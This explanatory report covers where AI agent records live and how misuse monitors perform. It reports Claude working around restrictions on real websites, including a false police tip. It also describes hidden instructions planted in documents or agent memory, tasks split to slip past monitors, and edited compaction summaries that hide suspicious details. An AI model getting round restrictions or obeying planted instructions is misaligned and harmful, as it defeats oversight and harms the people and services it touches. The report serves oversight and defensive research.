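An agent is a model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as running a program or searching the web, reads the result and chooses again until the task is finished. If the provider runs the loop, it can record each action as it happens, but if the customer runs it, the provider receives only what the client sends to the model.

Claude Managed Agents is Anthropic's service for this. *Scaling Managed Agents* divides it into three parts. The session is an append-only log of events, so the software adds entries at the end and doesn't rewrite earlier ones. The harness is the program that calls Claude and passes its requests to the right tools. The sandbox is the separate environment where Claude runs code and edits files.

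At first, Anthropic put all three in one container, a sealed-off environment on a server. If the container failed, the session was lost. If a session got stuck, its event stream looked the same whether the harness had a bug, the network had dropped some data or the container had gone offline. To find the cause, an engineer had to open the container, but it often held user data, so in practice Anthropic could not debug these sessions.

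Anthropic then moved the log out of the container. The harness now writes each event to the log as it works. When a harness crashes, a new one starts, uses the session's identifier to fetch the log and continues from the last event. If a sandbox fails, the harness reports this to Claude as a tool error, and Claude can request a new sandbox. Anthropic made these changes for reliability and speed, but investigators also need a log that survives crashes.

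Anthropic keeps session transcripts until the customer deletes them, and zero data retention (ZDR) doesn't cover them. With self-hosted Managed Agents, the customer stores the transcripts instead, so an investigator who wants to know what an agent did has to ask the customer.

A customer can also move only the sandbox. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes an arrangement in which tools run on the customer's own systems and sensitive files stay there, while the agent loop stays with Anthropic. Claude must read a tool's output to act on it, so whatever the tool returns from a patient file still leaves the pharmacy.

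OpenAI's agents endpoint has similar retention rules. OpenAI keeps the agent's application state until the customer deletes it, keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and excludes the endpoint from zero data retention (ZDR). Once those logs expire, the main record of what the agent did is one the customer can delete.

Files have their own retention schedules. If a model runs code in an OpenAI-hosted container through the Responses API, OpenAI deletes the container's data when the container expires. OpenAI keeps files that a customer uploads separately until the customer deletes them or they reach an expiry date the customer has set. A record may therefore still contain the command that created a spreadsheet after the spreadsheet has been deleted. Outside services apply their own retention rules to data the agent sends them.

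### What a session log adds to a chat log

Suppose the pharmacy chain asks a hosted agent to cancel duplicate refill orders, and the agent replies that it has cancelled 14. Three patients then complain that their orders were not duplicates. A chat log would contain only the request and the reply, which don't explain the mistake. In the session log, an investigator could look for the list of orders the agent read, the program it wrote to compare them and the program's output. These could show whether the agent's program was at fault, for example because it matched orders by surname alone, or whether the pharmacy's list was already wrong because it had the same order number twice.

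The log also separates the work of different agents. According to Anthropic's *Threads*, a session has one primary thread and may have child threads, which the coordinating agent starts for parts of the task. (These are unrelated to the message threads described above.) Each thread has its own list of events, status, running time and token count. Since October 2026, an agent can also write a workflow that runs many agents in phases, and the session's event stream includes each run's progress. If one of 50 agents cancelled the wrong orders, the investigator can look for the thread where it happened.

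The harness can fetch any stretch of the log by position, such as the few events before a particular action. An investigator could use the same positions to find out what Claude had read just before it cancelled the first wrong order.

However, the log can differ from what Claude received, because the harness can rearrange or shorten events before putting them in the context window. Anthropic guarantees only that the session is durable and open to inspection. An early warning that a surname match was unreliable might be in the log but absent from the context when Claude wrote its program. To establish what information the model had at that moment, the investigator would also need to know how the harness prepared the context.

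The stored record also leaves out some material, and customers can remove more. Anthropic's *Reference* lists the event types that a session stores and notes that event deltas, the partial updates sent while an event is in progress, exist only in the live stream. The software that writes the log only adds to it, but the customer can delete a transcript. For hosted memory, where an agent keeps notes for later sessions, Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes an audit log that connects each memory to the agent and session it came from. Customers can redact content from that history too. Running a task again may not reproduce what the log shows, because the model may choose differently and the websites it visited may have changed.

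A provider that holds the session can also enforce rules that depend on what has already happened in it. Since 7 October 2026, the web-fetching tool in Claude Managed Agents has opened only addresses that have already appeared in the session, such as in a user's message, a search result or a page it fetched earlier. An address that appears only in Claude's own writing, an attached document or the output of most other tools doesn't count. Anthropic introduced the rule to make it harder to steal data. For example, a document might contain a hidden instruction telling the agent to open a web address with patients' names added to the end. Even if the agent obeyed, the fetch would fail because no user message or search result had contained that address. The customer can still allow any address by putting it in a user message.

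### How long it takes to find an incident

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during testing and internal use. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal.

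In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to outlets including *Fortune* and *The Business Times*.

The two months cover both finding and reporting the incident, so Anthropic may have found it sooner. Still, this was close to the easiest case for oversight, because Anthropic both built and used the model and didn't need to ask a customer for a transcript. Keeping a record makes it possible to discover an incident later, but someone still has to review the record.

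A delay that long would matter even more in a customer's product, because several of the provider's copies would be gone by then. The table covers a case where the last activity was two months ago, the customer has deleted nothing, and no legal duty or safety flag has extended the retention period.

| Arrangement | What the provider would still have after two months |
|---|---|
| OpenAI stored response | Perhaps nothing, since OpenAI promises only 30 days |
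| OpenAI conversation object | The messages and tool items, including any the customer inserted |
| OpenAI WebSocket mode with storage off | Nothing from the connection |
| Anthropic message thread | Nothing from the thread |
| OpenAI agents endpoint | The agent's application state |
| Claude Managed Agents | The session transcript |
| Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents | No transcript, because the customer stores it |

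A hosted agent's API can stream a session's events while the agent is working, so overseers don't have to wait for an investigation to find a problem. An automated check could detect a form submission to a government website and alert someone within seconds, but only if its designers had anticipated that action. After the incidents, Anthropic took the less targeted step of suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

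## The client keeps the agent's memory

The client can also store an agent's notes. The provider then receives them only when the client's software loads them into a request. Anthropic's memory tool works this way.

### How one fact travels

Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes six operations that Claude can request on a directory called `/memories`: viewing, creating, deleting and renaming files, and replacing and inserting text in them. Only the customer's application can carry them out, and it returns the result with its next request. The application also decides whether `/memories` stands for a folder, entries in a database or a set of encrypted files.

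A developer turns the tool on with one line in the request. The API then adds an instruction to the system prompt telling Claude to look at its memory before doing anything else and to record its progress as it works.

Suppose a patient tells the refill assistant that arthritis makes child-resistant caps hard to open:

1. The pharmacy's server sends the message to Anthropic with the memory tool turned on.
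2. Claude asks to view the directory, and the server replies that it is empty.
3. Claude asks the server to create a file, `packaging.txt`, with the text "Prefers easy-open caps (arthritis)".
4. The server saves the file and reports success.

Six weeks later, the patient starts a new chat and orders a refill:

5. Claude asks to view the directory, and the server returns the file's name and size.
6. Claude asks for the file, and the server returns its text.
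7. Claude adds easy-open caps to the order.

| Stage | What Anthropic receives | What the pharmacy can do | What the patient can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude saves the fact | The patient's message; Claude also writes the note on Anthropic's servers | Read the chat and the file | The chat |
| The six weeks in between | Nothing | Read, change or delete the file | Nothing, unless the pharmacy displays the file |
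| The new chat begins | The new message and the file's name and size | Read everything | The new chat |
| Claude opens the file | Whatever text the server returns | Choose what to return | Claude's answer |

If Claude never opened the file in the second chat, Anthropic would learn only that a file called `packaging.txt` existed.

Even when the text does arrive, Anthropic can't tell from the request whether it matches what Claude wrote. The pharmacy may have changed it for a good reason. Claude usually refuses to save sensitive information, but Anthropic advises customers who want a stronger guarantee to remove such data before writing the file. A filter that does this might delete "(arthritis)" from Claude's note.

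The note is also Claude's paraphrase, so if the patient later denies asking for easy-open caps, the pharmacy would need the transcript to see what the patient typed.

The memory tool is compatible with zero data retention (ZDR) because the customer stores the files. ZDR does not limit how long the pharmacy keeps a patient's notes.

The customer is also responsible for security. Its software must reject any request for a file outside the directory, or Claude might open other files on the server. If the pharmacy gives each patient a separate directory, a mistake in this check could expose one patient's notes in another patient's chat.

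### Memory that the provider holds

ChatGPT and the Claude apps can remember facts about a person from one chat to the next. Their providers store these memories during and between chats, and users can inspect them only as far as the product allows. The programmer Simon Willison was glad that users can see and edit Claude's memory, which resolved one of his complaints about ChatGPT's version. Claude also keeps a separate memory for each project, so that notes from a confidential discussion don't turn up in unrelated work.

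Businesses that use Claude Managed Agents can have Anthropic host memory files in a store that several agents can share. The customer can export the files or manage them through the API. Each change creates a version that nobody can alter, according to i-SCOOP, a technology website. The versions belong to the store, so they remain when an agent deletes the file.

Anthropic's *Memory Versions* lists operations for retrieving and redacting old versions, and the record includes who performed each operation. According to notes published by dsebastien, redaction removes a version's text, file path and hash but leaves the time of the change and the identity of whoever made it. An investigator could therefore establish that a particular session changed a patient's file on 3 March, even after the pharmacy had redacted what the session wrote.

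With the client-side memory tool, the customer has to build this history. When Claude uses the tool's `create` operation for a file that already exists, the customer's software may return an error or overwrite the old file, and Anthropic accepts either. If the software overwrites the file without a backup, the earlier text is lost. A customer that saves a copy before each change can keep a full history without giving the provider the files.

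### State the client holds but can't read

The pharmacy can read `packaging.txt`, but not some of the other material that providers ask clients to keep.

OpenAI's models reason before they answer, and OpenAI doesn't show customers the full reasoning. It can store the reasoning for the next turn or, when storage is off, encrypt it and return it to the client, which sends it back with later requests. A response quoted in a developer forum thread, *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)*, contains a long encrypted string beside a short readable summary headed "Formulating a short introduction". The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) that the client has to carry the transcript forward in stateless and zero-retention modes, and that encryption lets the provider include hidden reasoning in it.

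Compaction can put more of the conversation out of the customer's reach. The developer sets a limit, 200,000 tokens in OpenAI's example. When the conversation exceeds that limit, OpenAI's server condenses the history into an encrypted compaction item, returns the item with the reply and continues from the shorter version. The client sends the item back on later turns and may leave out everything that came before it. OpenAI describes the item as opaque and not meant for people to interpret.

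Developers can also request compaction through a separate endpoint. It returns all the user's messages followed by one compaction item, according to OpenAI's *Compact a response*. OpenAI documentation quoted in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID* says the item replaces the assistant's messages, the tool calls and their results, and the earlier encrypted reasoning. In a compacted refill chat, the pharmacy could still read the patient's questions, but the assistant's answers and the stock database results would be inside the item.

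The encrypted item can also affect which tools the model can call. If a developer adds a tool partway through a conversation, automatic compaction saves the tool's description inside the item. The model can then call that tool in later turns, but someone reading the compacted history would find no mention of it.

#### Custody without a way to check

A customer that saves the full transcript separately still has every visible message but can't check whether the compacted version is accurate. Suppose the stock database listed a tablet as 5 mg and the compaction item recorded 50 mg. The pharmacy would probably discover the error only when the assistant gave a wrong answer. The pharmacy could ask the model which strength was recorded, but the model would generate a new reply that might not match the item.

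Erasing personal data is also harder. If a patient asks the pharmacy to remove a relative's name from a chat, the pharmacy can't search the encrypted item for it. The safe course is to delete the item, remove the name from the transcript and compact the conversation again.

OpenAI can decrypt the encrypted item each time the client returns it, use the contents to answer, and store nothing afterwards. OpenAI says this is compatible with zero data retention (ZDR) when the `store` setting is off. To read the item, an outside investigator would need the customer to provide it and OpenAI to provide the means of decrypting it.

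The protection also depends on how the provider manages its keys. In Green's tests, OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems both accepted encrypted reasoning from a different account. He inferred that each company probably used a single key for all its customers. If so, anyone who stole that key could read the reasoning in any saved transcript they obtained, including those of ZDR customers.

Anthropic has since restricted this on Claude Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, where only the account that created a thinking block, or a linked account, can use it. If any other account sends the block, Anthropic drops it and the model answers without it. Anthropic wants to prevent leaked transcripts from exposing private information in Claude's reasoning, and to stop banned users from moving harvested transcripts to new accounts. It could enforce this rule with or without separate keys, so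 the change doesn't answer Green's question about how the data is encrypted.

Other companies have made similar choices about compaction. xAI's *Advanced API Usage* describes an encrypted item that developers must send back unmodified. The Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting AI agents to code editors and other programs, has a field for a readable summary of what compaction kept, but agents don't have to fill it in.

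### Anthropic's readable summaries

Customers can read the result of Anthropic's compaction. On Anthropic's servers, Claude summarizes the older turns, and the API returns the summary as text in a compaction block. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, the customer can request a summary when it wants one, or the API can generate one when the input reaches a set number of tokens. The customer sends the block back with later requests, as with OpenAI's item.

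*Automatic context compaction* (Navid, 2025) demonstrates the first method with an agent that handles five customer support tickets. The program prompts for a summary whenever a request exceeds 5,000 tokens, a limit set low for the demonstration. The first compaction replaced 15 messages with one block. The request just before it was 5,026 tokens long, and the next was 2,087.

The program prints both summaries it received, so a reader can compare them. After two tickets, the summary included the tracking number that a customer named John Williams had reported as invalid. After four tickets, the new summary still included his complaint but not the number. If Williams had written again, the number would no longer have been in the agent's context. A developer who noticed this could change the summary instructions or save tracking numbers in a memory file. If the program had received an encrypted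 item instead, the developer would have had no summary to compare.

This kind of loss is expected because the summary is meant to help Claude finish the task. Under the default instructions in Anthropic's *Compaction*, the summary should include whatever would be useful for continuing, such as the current state and the next steps. A customer that needs evidence should keep the original messages.

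Thinking blocks remain encrypted, so the summary also doesn't make Claude's reasoning readable. A customer can check that the summary includes "5 mg" but can't read the full reasoning that led Claude to recommend it.

Compaction also affects what the provider can monitor. Anthropic's servers process the full older conversation when they write the summary. If the client then drops the original messages, a classifier examining a later request has only the summary and the newer turns. Customers can replace the default summary instructions, so they can tell Claude to leave out patients' names, but they could also have it omit details that would make a later request look suspicious. Anthropic could catch this by examining the full conversation during compaction, or by comparing the summary with earlier requests if it had kept them.

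### When a bad entry outlasts its session

A mistake in an ordinary chat usually affects only that chat, but a mistake that an agent saves in memory can affect every later session that loads the file. An agent that misreads a prescription and records a daily dose as 50 mg may repeat the figure for months, and each time it will look like an established fact.

Someone can also plant the error. An agent may read emails, web pages and documents from strangers, and one of these could contain an instruction disguised as a user's standing preference. If the agent saves it, the agent may not take the harmful action until weeks later, in a session where it never opens the original source. A monitor examining that session would find a note in the agent's own memory and a request that seems to follow from it.

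Bad memory entries are more likely to have an effect because the memory tool's API includes an instruction for Claude to check its memory at the start of each task. If 20 agents share a memory store, one bad entry can mislead all of them.

A customer can't search encrypted reasoning for planted instructions. This matters because a model is much more likely to follow such instructions when they appear in its own earlier reasoning, according to Willison's (2026) summary of a paper on encrypted reasoning. Anthropic's account restriction helps against reasoning brought in from a stranger's account, but it wouldn't block reasoning that went wrong within the customer's own account.

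#### What integrity checks can catch

The checks in *Epistemic Policy Divergence* and those of Giovanny and colleagues, which caught every altered conversation history in their tests, could also protect memory files. A pharmacy could compute a hash whenever Claude saves a file and check it before loading the file. This would catch an intruder who changed the dose in the pharmacy's database but couldn't reach the stored hash.

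The same check would miss a false statement that Claude itself had saved. If Claude copied the wrong dose from a supplier's email, the hash would be computed from the wrong dose and would match every time. The conversation checks had a similar gap, but it probably matters more for memory, because agents write their own memories from what they read.

#### Finding and removing the entry

Recording where each memory entry came from helps an investigator trace it. Anthropic's hosted memory keeps an audit log and also shows updates as events in the session, so the investigator can go straight to the point where the agent saved the entry. A plain file on the customer's server contains no record of its origin unless the customer's software adds one. The software could attach the session's identifier and the time, along with a warning if the agent had been reading material from outside the company.

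Version history lets a customer return to an earlier state. i-SCOOP reports that Anthropic keeps hosted versions for 30 days, and the most recent ones for longer. If a pharmacy finds a two-month-old bad entry in a file that changes daily, the last clean version may be gone, though it probably still exists if the file rarely changes. There is no command to restore an old version, so the customer has to retrieve the text and write it back without erasing correct entries made since. Restoring the file does not reverse orders the agent has already placed.

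Users can catch errors that no automatic check would recognise. A patient who reads "takes 50 mg daily" knows at once if that is wrong. But few people will regularly read hundreds of notes, and a planted instruction may look like an ordinary preference. The pharmacy would also have to build a page where patients can see their files, because the memory tool doesn't provide one.

Deleting old memory entries can limit how long an undetected bad entry does damage, depending on how the customer measures age. Anthropic suggests periodically deleting memory files that have not been accessed for a long time. This removes forgotten notes, but not a bad instruction that Claude reads every day. Deleting entries a fixed time after they were written would remove that instruction too, but it would also delete useful facts such as the patient's arthritis.

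The customer can also stop an agent from saving anything while it handles untrusted material. Hosted stores can be read-only for some agents, which i-SCOOP calls the safer default for untrusted input. A pharmacy could give read-only memory access to the agent that reads suppliers' emails, and let another agent save patients' preferences from their own chats. The email agent couldn't save what it learned for later sessions, but that may be acceptable for its task.

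### Bringing records back from employees' machines

Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's general-purpose agent, can both run sessions on a user's own machine. If a company wants to know what an agent did on an employee's laptop, it would normally have to obtain the laptop or rely on the employee.

Anthropic's Compliance API lets an organisation retrieve chats, files, a record of user and administrator activity, and transcripts of local Cowork and Claude Code sessions. Anthropic keeps a central copy of these local transcripts for six years by default. If the organisation has set a finite retention period for conversations, that period applies instead. For organisations with Anthropic's configuration for US health data, the transcripts are kept for 30 days.

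Collection starts only when the organisation's Primary Owner, its highest-ranking administrator, turns on the Compliance API. Anthropic warns that local transcripts and activity events from before then were never captured and cannot be added later, so it advises companies to set up collection before giving employees access.

The API doesn't capture local sessions covered by zero data retention (ZDR). A company that chooses ZDR for Claude Code to keep its source code off Anthropic's servers also gives up the central transcripts and would have to collect its own.

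According to Anthropic, a company's ZDR arrangement doesn't cover Claude Code sessions when the developer signs in with a personal account. The company's central record would presumably miss those sessions too. Companies can enforce a setting that requires employees to log in to the right organisation.

#### Telemetry

Telemetry is a stream of data about how software is running, such as usage and performance. Organisations can send it from Claude Code and Cowork to monitoring systems that they choose. What it reveals depends on the product and its settings:

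| Source | Conversation text | Other personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance API | Included | A record of users' and administrators' actions |
| Claude Code telemetry | Prompts excluded unless the company opts in | Operational data |
| Cowork telemetry, current versions | Prompts, replies and tool inputs excluded unless the company opts in | Always includes email addresses and the paths of connected folders |

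Some older versions of Cowork send conversation text unless the company has restricted them to metadata. Even without any text, a folder path ending in "grievance against manager" or "cancer treatment" can reveal something to the monitoring team that the employee may not have meant to share. Anthropic suggests that organisations filter out paths and email addresses when they receive the data, if their rules require it.

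A company with ZDR could use Claude Code's opt-in prompt logging to keep its own record. Anthropic would ordinarily store nothing, while the company would keep the prompts for as long as its monitoring system allowed.

Another feature, inference hooks, lets a company screen prompts before Claude receives them. Each prompt from Claude chat, Cowork or Claude Code first goes to a server, run by the company's security team or a contractor, that allows or blocks it. If an employee pasted a list of patients into Cowork, the server could block the prompt. The drawback is that the server receives every prompt, including the harmless ones.

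#### What employees lose

With the Compliance API on and no custom retention period, a session on an employee's laptop can leave a six-year record that the employer can search. That record could include a question about a medical condition typed between two work tasks, or a draft complaint about a colleague. The employee may reasonably think of the session as more private than a chat on a website.

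Who can read this record depends on how the company issues its access keys. A key created by the Primary Owner can cover every organisation under the same parent company, or just one. Anthropic recommends sending the data to a security team that already reviews such logs, on the grounds that a record nobody reviews isn't a control. This review makes it more likely that someone will notice a dangerous agent action or read an employee's private remarks.

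A company can shorten the retention period to as little as 30 days, but the setting applies to the whole organisation and doesn't cover copies the company makes. In Anthropic's example, a company called Pluto adopts a short period because its payments team needs one, and its reviewer copies whatever Pluto must keep into a separate archive before Anthropic deletes it. An employee who knew only the official retention period would underestimate how long the employer could read the conversation.

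## Experiments on detecting misuse across many conversations

Some misuse can't be detected from any single request, because each request is ordinary and only the combination is harmful. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) gives the example of people who used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. They asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as honest applicants do. A filter that examined each request separately couldn't refuse theirs without also refusing those of honest applicants.

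Misuse of agents can also be spread across sessions. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites a hacking campaign against thirty targets in which the operators gave Claude Code small tasks that looked like defensive work. Anthropic identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

A stateful monitor is a detector that judges a request together with earlier ones. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls the group of requests over which the monitor adds up evidence its accumulation unit. Suppose the job fraudster uses a careers website whose 50,000 visitors all share one API key. A monitor whose unit is the conversation never connects a cover letter in one chat with interview answers in another. A monitor whose unit is the person can connect them, while one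 whose unit is the API key mixes the fraudster's requests with those of all the other visitors. Who can run each kind of monitor depends on who holds the conversations and who knows which person sent them.

### One user's history

Brown and colleagues (2025) assume that the provider can link all of a user's requests, even across separate conversations. They compare judging each prompt alone, judging a rolling window of the most recent prompts, and judging a buffer of the most suspicious ones.

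The researchers first needed harmful tasks that would test a monitor properly. Leading models answered most questions in existing misuse tests without refusing, and weaker models could solve many of the others. So the researchers built a set called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. They had a model write 4,800 candidate questions and kept the 4,042 on which several strong models agreed on the answer. A safety-trained model refused 1,227 of these. After the researchers removed those that weaker models could answer, only 50 biology questions remained. The set also includes some cybersecurity questions. The researchers share it only under controlled access.

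For the detection tests, a model divided the refused questions into smaller ones that looked ordinary. The harmless prompts came from dividing questions in an older test that leading models do answer. Both sets covered similar subjects, so a detector couldn't do well just by recognising the topic.

#### Measuring a detector with AUC

The study reports its results as AUC, the area under a curve that plots a detector's catch rate against its false-alarm rate at every threshold. AUC equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A detector that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

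Suppose a detector scores two harmful prompts at 0.9 and 0.6, and three harmless prompts at 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a harmful prompt with a harmless one. The harmful prompt scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta that labels text as safe or unsafe, had an AUC of only 0.60 on single prompts from divided tasks, compared with 0.71 on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. After the researchers fine-tuned it on a fifth of the test prompts, its AUC rose to 0.89 for jailbreaks but only to 0.76 for divided tasks.

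#### The rolling window and the suspicion buffer

A rolling window gives the classifier a user's latest prompts. In this study, the window held fewer than 100 because the classifier can take only a limited amount of text. This method worked well when about half the prompts were harmful but failed when harmful prompts were rare, because ordinary ones pushed them out of the window.

The fine-tuned Llama Guard scores each prompt as it arrives, and the suspicion buffer keeps up to 30 of the highest-scoring prompts instead of the most recent ones. When the user sends a new request, a classifier reads the buffered prompts from most to least suspicious and labels the user as harmful or harmless. If the label is harmful, the service refuses that user's later requests. The tests used simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 prompts.

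| Classifier | AUC on single prompts | AUC with the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3-70B, 70 billion parameters | 0.71 | 0.86 |

Llama-3-70B, the larger model, started lower than Llama Guard but finished higher. Brown and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, a model's ability to work with new material in its context window without further training. Llama Guard had learned to label one prompt at a time, but using the buffer requires noticing that several unremarkable prompts fit together. Llama-3-70B, a general-purpose model, is better at such reasoning. The two models differ in training as well as size, so the experiment doesn't show how much each difference contributed. Both are also well behind current models, which may gain more from a buffer.

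The buffer still depends on the score that each prompt gets on its own. Take a user with 400 prompts, of which 12 are harmful and spread evenly through the history. A window of the last 90 contains about three of the 12. The buffer has room for all of them, but they have to outscore almost all of the 388 harmless prompts. At an AUC of 0.76, a harmless prompt outscores a harmful one 24 per cent of the time:

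0.24 × 388 ≈ 93

So on average, 93 harmless prompts would rank above a given harmful one, and the buffer holds only 30. Some harmful prompts would score far above the average and enter the buffer, but many would not. This helps explain why the false-alarm rate still rose sharply for every classifier when harmful prompts were a small part of the history. In one respect, the calculation makes detection look harder than it would be in real use, because most people's ordinary prompts are about topics like cooking or spreadsheets, which are easier to tell apart from questions about pathogens.

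#### Who could keep the buffer

The monitor here accumulates information about each user across all of their conversations. A provider could do this even with a stateless API, as long as it kept the buffer after each conversation ended and the customer sent a stable identifier for each end user. Without such identifiers, questions from 30 of the pharmacy chain's patients could look like one person's plan. The customer could also run the same monitor on its own records.

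A buffer of 30 prompts is much less than a full transcript, but the provider would have to keep a buffer for every user. An innocent person's buffer would hold the most unusual things that person had asked, which may also be the most private. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider couldn't keep these prompts unless an exception applied.

The assumption of one traceable user can also fail, because a person can open several accounts. Brown and colleagues reply that new accounts take time and money to set up and that switching between them can look unusual. They suggest that providers could check identity or payment details more strictly.

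### One conversation and the reply about to be sent

A monitor that works within one conversation doesn't need stored history, even with a stateless API. Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed a lightweight monitor of this kind in 2025 that judges the user's requests as they accumulate over a session.

In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested misuse detection that uses the user's messages but not the assistant's answers. They argue that the answers matter just as much. If two people ask the same five questions, and one gets a general overview each time while the other gets working details, only the second conversation is dangerous.

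The paper's own monitor, TurnGate, reads the conversation and the model's next reply before the user receives it, then passes or blocks that reply. It is meant to block at the first turn where sending the reply would give a capable person enough information to carry out the harmful aim. If that is turn 5, a block at turn 3 is early, and a block at turn 6 is a miss because the user already has the information.

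To train and test TurnGate, the researchers generated 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless dialogues on chemistry and cybersecurity. The harmless dialogues used similar technical language for legitimate purposes. TurnGate is built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The researchers trained it first on labelled turns and then with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for blocking on time and penalised it for blocking too early, too late or by mistake.

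| Monitor and underlying model | What it reads | Harmless dialogues left alone | Harmful dialogues missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Conversation and pending reply | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Sequential monitor, Qwen3-4B | User's requests only | 89.8% | 83.1% |
| Sequential monitor, GPT-5.2 | User's requests only | 64.8% | 41.2% |
| General instructions, GPT-5.2 | Conversation and pending reply | 82.6% | 78.7% |
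| TurnGate, Qwen3-4B | Conversation and pending reply | 83.4% | 17.7% |

Access to the reply isn't enough. GPT-5.2 had the same material as TurnGate and interrupted about as many harmless dialogues, but it missed more than four times as many harmful ones. Much of TurnGate's advantage came from training. It missed 37.9 per cent of harmful dialogues after the supervised stage, and reinforcement learning reduced this to 17.7 per cent. The comparison also puts the sequential monitor at a disadvantage, because it had only written instructions and no training on these dialogues.

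TurnGate blocked 41.4 per cent of the harmful dialogues at the right turn and 40.9 per cent too early. It also blocked one in six of the harmless dialogues. The researchers had chosen the harmless dialogues to resemble the harmful ones, so this figure doesn't measure how often TurnGate would interrupt an ordinary chat.

TurnGate performed worse on subjects it had not been trained on. When trained only on chemistry, it missed 50.3 per cent of harmful cybersecurity dialogues, compared with 20.8 per cent when trained on cybersecurity. It was also vulnerable to repeated attempts. A simulated attacker who could keep adapting succeeded on 26 per cent of tasks after one round and on nearly 68 per cent after five.

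Both monitors use the conversation as the accumulation unit, and TurnGate also uses the pending reply. Any provider can supply these inputs, although with a stateless API it has only the client's version of the earlier turns. A customer can also supply them by placing the monitor between the model and the user. Both methods can run under ZDR. The drawback is delay, because the service has to hold each reply until the check is complete. Neither monitor links a new conversation to the same person's earlier ones.

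### Long agent transcripts

An agent that works for hours can produce a single transcript far longer than a chat. All the evidence is then in one place, but the monitor may miss it.

Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, studied an agent that reads a user's emails, works out how much she owes each friend and sends the payments. In some transcripts the agent broke a rule, for example by paying an address that differed by one letter from the right one, or by spending from the dining budget when the user had allowed only the resort budget. The researchers lengthened the transcripts with irrelevant searches until some exceeded 50,000 tokens. They asked seven Claude models, from the 3.5 to the 4.5 generation, to rate each transcript's suspiciousness from 1 to 5.

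Their main measure is the suspicion gap:

gap = average score of harmful transcripts − average score of harmless transcripts

If monitors give harmful behaviour an average score of 4.2 and harmless behaviour 2.5, the gap is 1.7. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the monitor, the gap fell to about zero in transcripts of more than 50,000 tokens. In some long transcripts, monitors scored harmless behaviour higher than harmful behaviour. The researchers call this paranoia and think it happens because a model that can no longer keep the facts straight scores on general suspicion instead.

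Their remedy uses two model calls. The first reads the whole transcript and writes a ledger, a short neutral list of relevant facts. For the misspelt address, the ledger would include the address the user gave and the address the agent paid. The second call reads only the ledger and gives the score. With Sonnet 4.5, the gap rose above 1.5 for most types of violation, even in the longest transcripts.

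When payments resembled money laundering, Claude Haiku 4.5 often refused to judge the transcript, apparently because it treated the question as a request for help. It refused every time in transcripts shorter than 40,000 tokens. Asking it in neutral terms to extract facts also avoided these refusals, but some ledgers were so neutral that the second call no longer flagged the payments as suspicious. Haiku 3.5, the weakest model, improved little on the harder violations even with a ledger.

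Newer models can handle much longer inputs but still have the problem. *Classifier Context Rot* tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 on transcripts in which a coding agent takes a subtly dangerous action. The models missed the action 2 to 30 times more often when it came after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity than when it appeared alone. Repeating the monitor's instructions at intervals helped somewhat. A provider that tests its monitor only on short transcripts will therefore probably overestimate how well it works on long ones.

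The monitors in these studies accumulate evidence over one agent's transcript. With a hosted agent such as Claude Managed Agents, the provider has the session log and can supply it. If the customer stores the transcript, the customer has to run the monitor or hand the transcript over. Either way, the monitor needs the original events, because a compacted summary may leave out a one-letter difference between two addresses.

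### Requests from every account

A person who uses several accounts evades a monitor that adds up evidence by conversation or by user. Two studies instead compare each request with traffic from all users.

#### Matching by purpose

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes the hardest case for the provider, in which it has no trustworthy information about who sent any request. The system links requests by purpose, so it can connect separate chats that share no wording.

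TwinGate turns each request into two vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent text so that software can measure how similar two texts are. One vector captures what the request says on the surface. The other comes from a model trained to place requests with the same harmful aim close together, and to push harmless requests away from them. The system then works as follows:

1. If the surface meaning is almost identical to that of an earlier request, TwinGate repeats its earlier decision.
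2. Otherwise, if the purpose vector is close enough to that of any earlier request, it blocks the new one.
3. If neither applies, it allows the request.
4. It stores both vectors and the decision for later comparisons.

Without the first step, thousands of users asking the same harmless question would look like a coordinated group.

The researchers built a dataset of 3.62 million requests, including about 8,700 harmful aims and 250,000 harmless ones that were split into separate requests. When tested on aims that weren't in its training data, TwinGate blocked at least one request for more than 76 per cent of the harmful aims, and blocked fewer than 0.2 per cent of harmless requests. Its first block came at request 2.65 on average, so a user typically received one or two answers before being blocked. In the same tests, a monitor based on Yueh-Han and colleagues' method wrongly flagged more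 than 10 per cent of harmless requests.

At a rate of 0.2 per cent per request, frequent users are more likely than occasional users to be blocked by mistake at least once. If errors were independent, a person who sent 100 harmless requests would have an 18 per cent chance of at least one mistaken block (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰).

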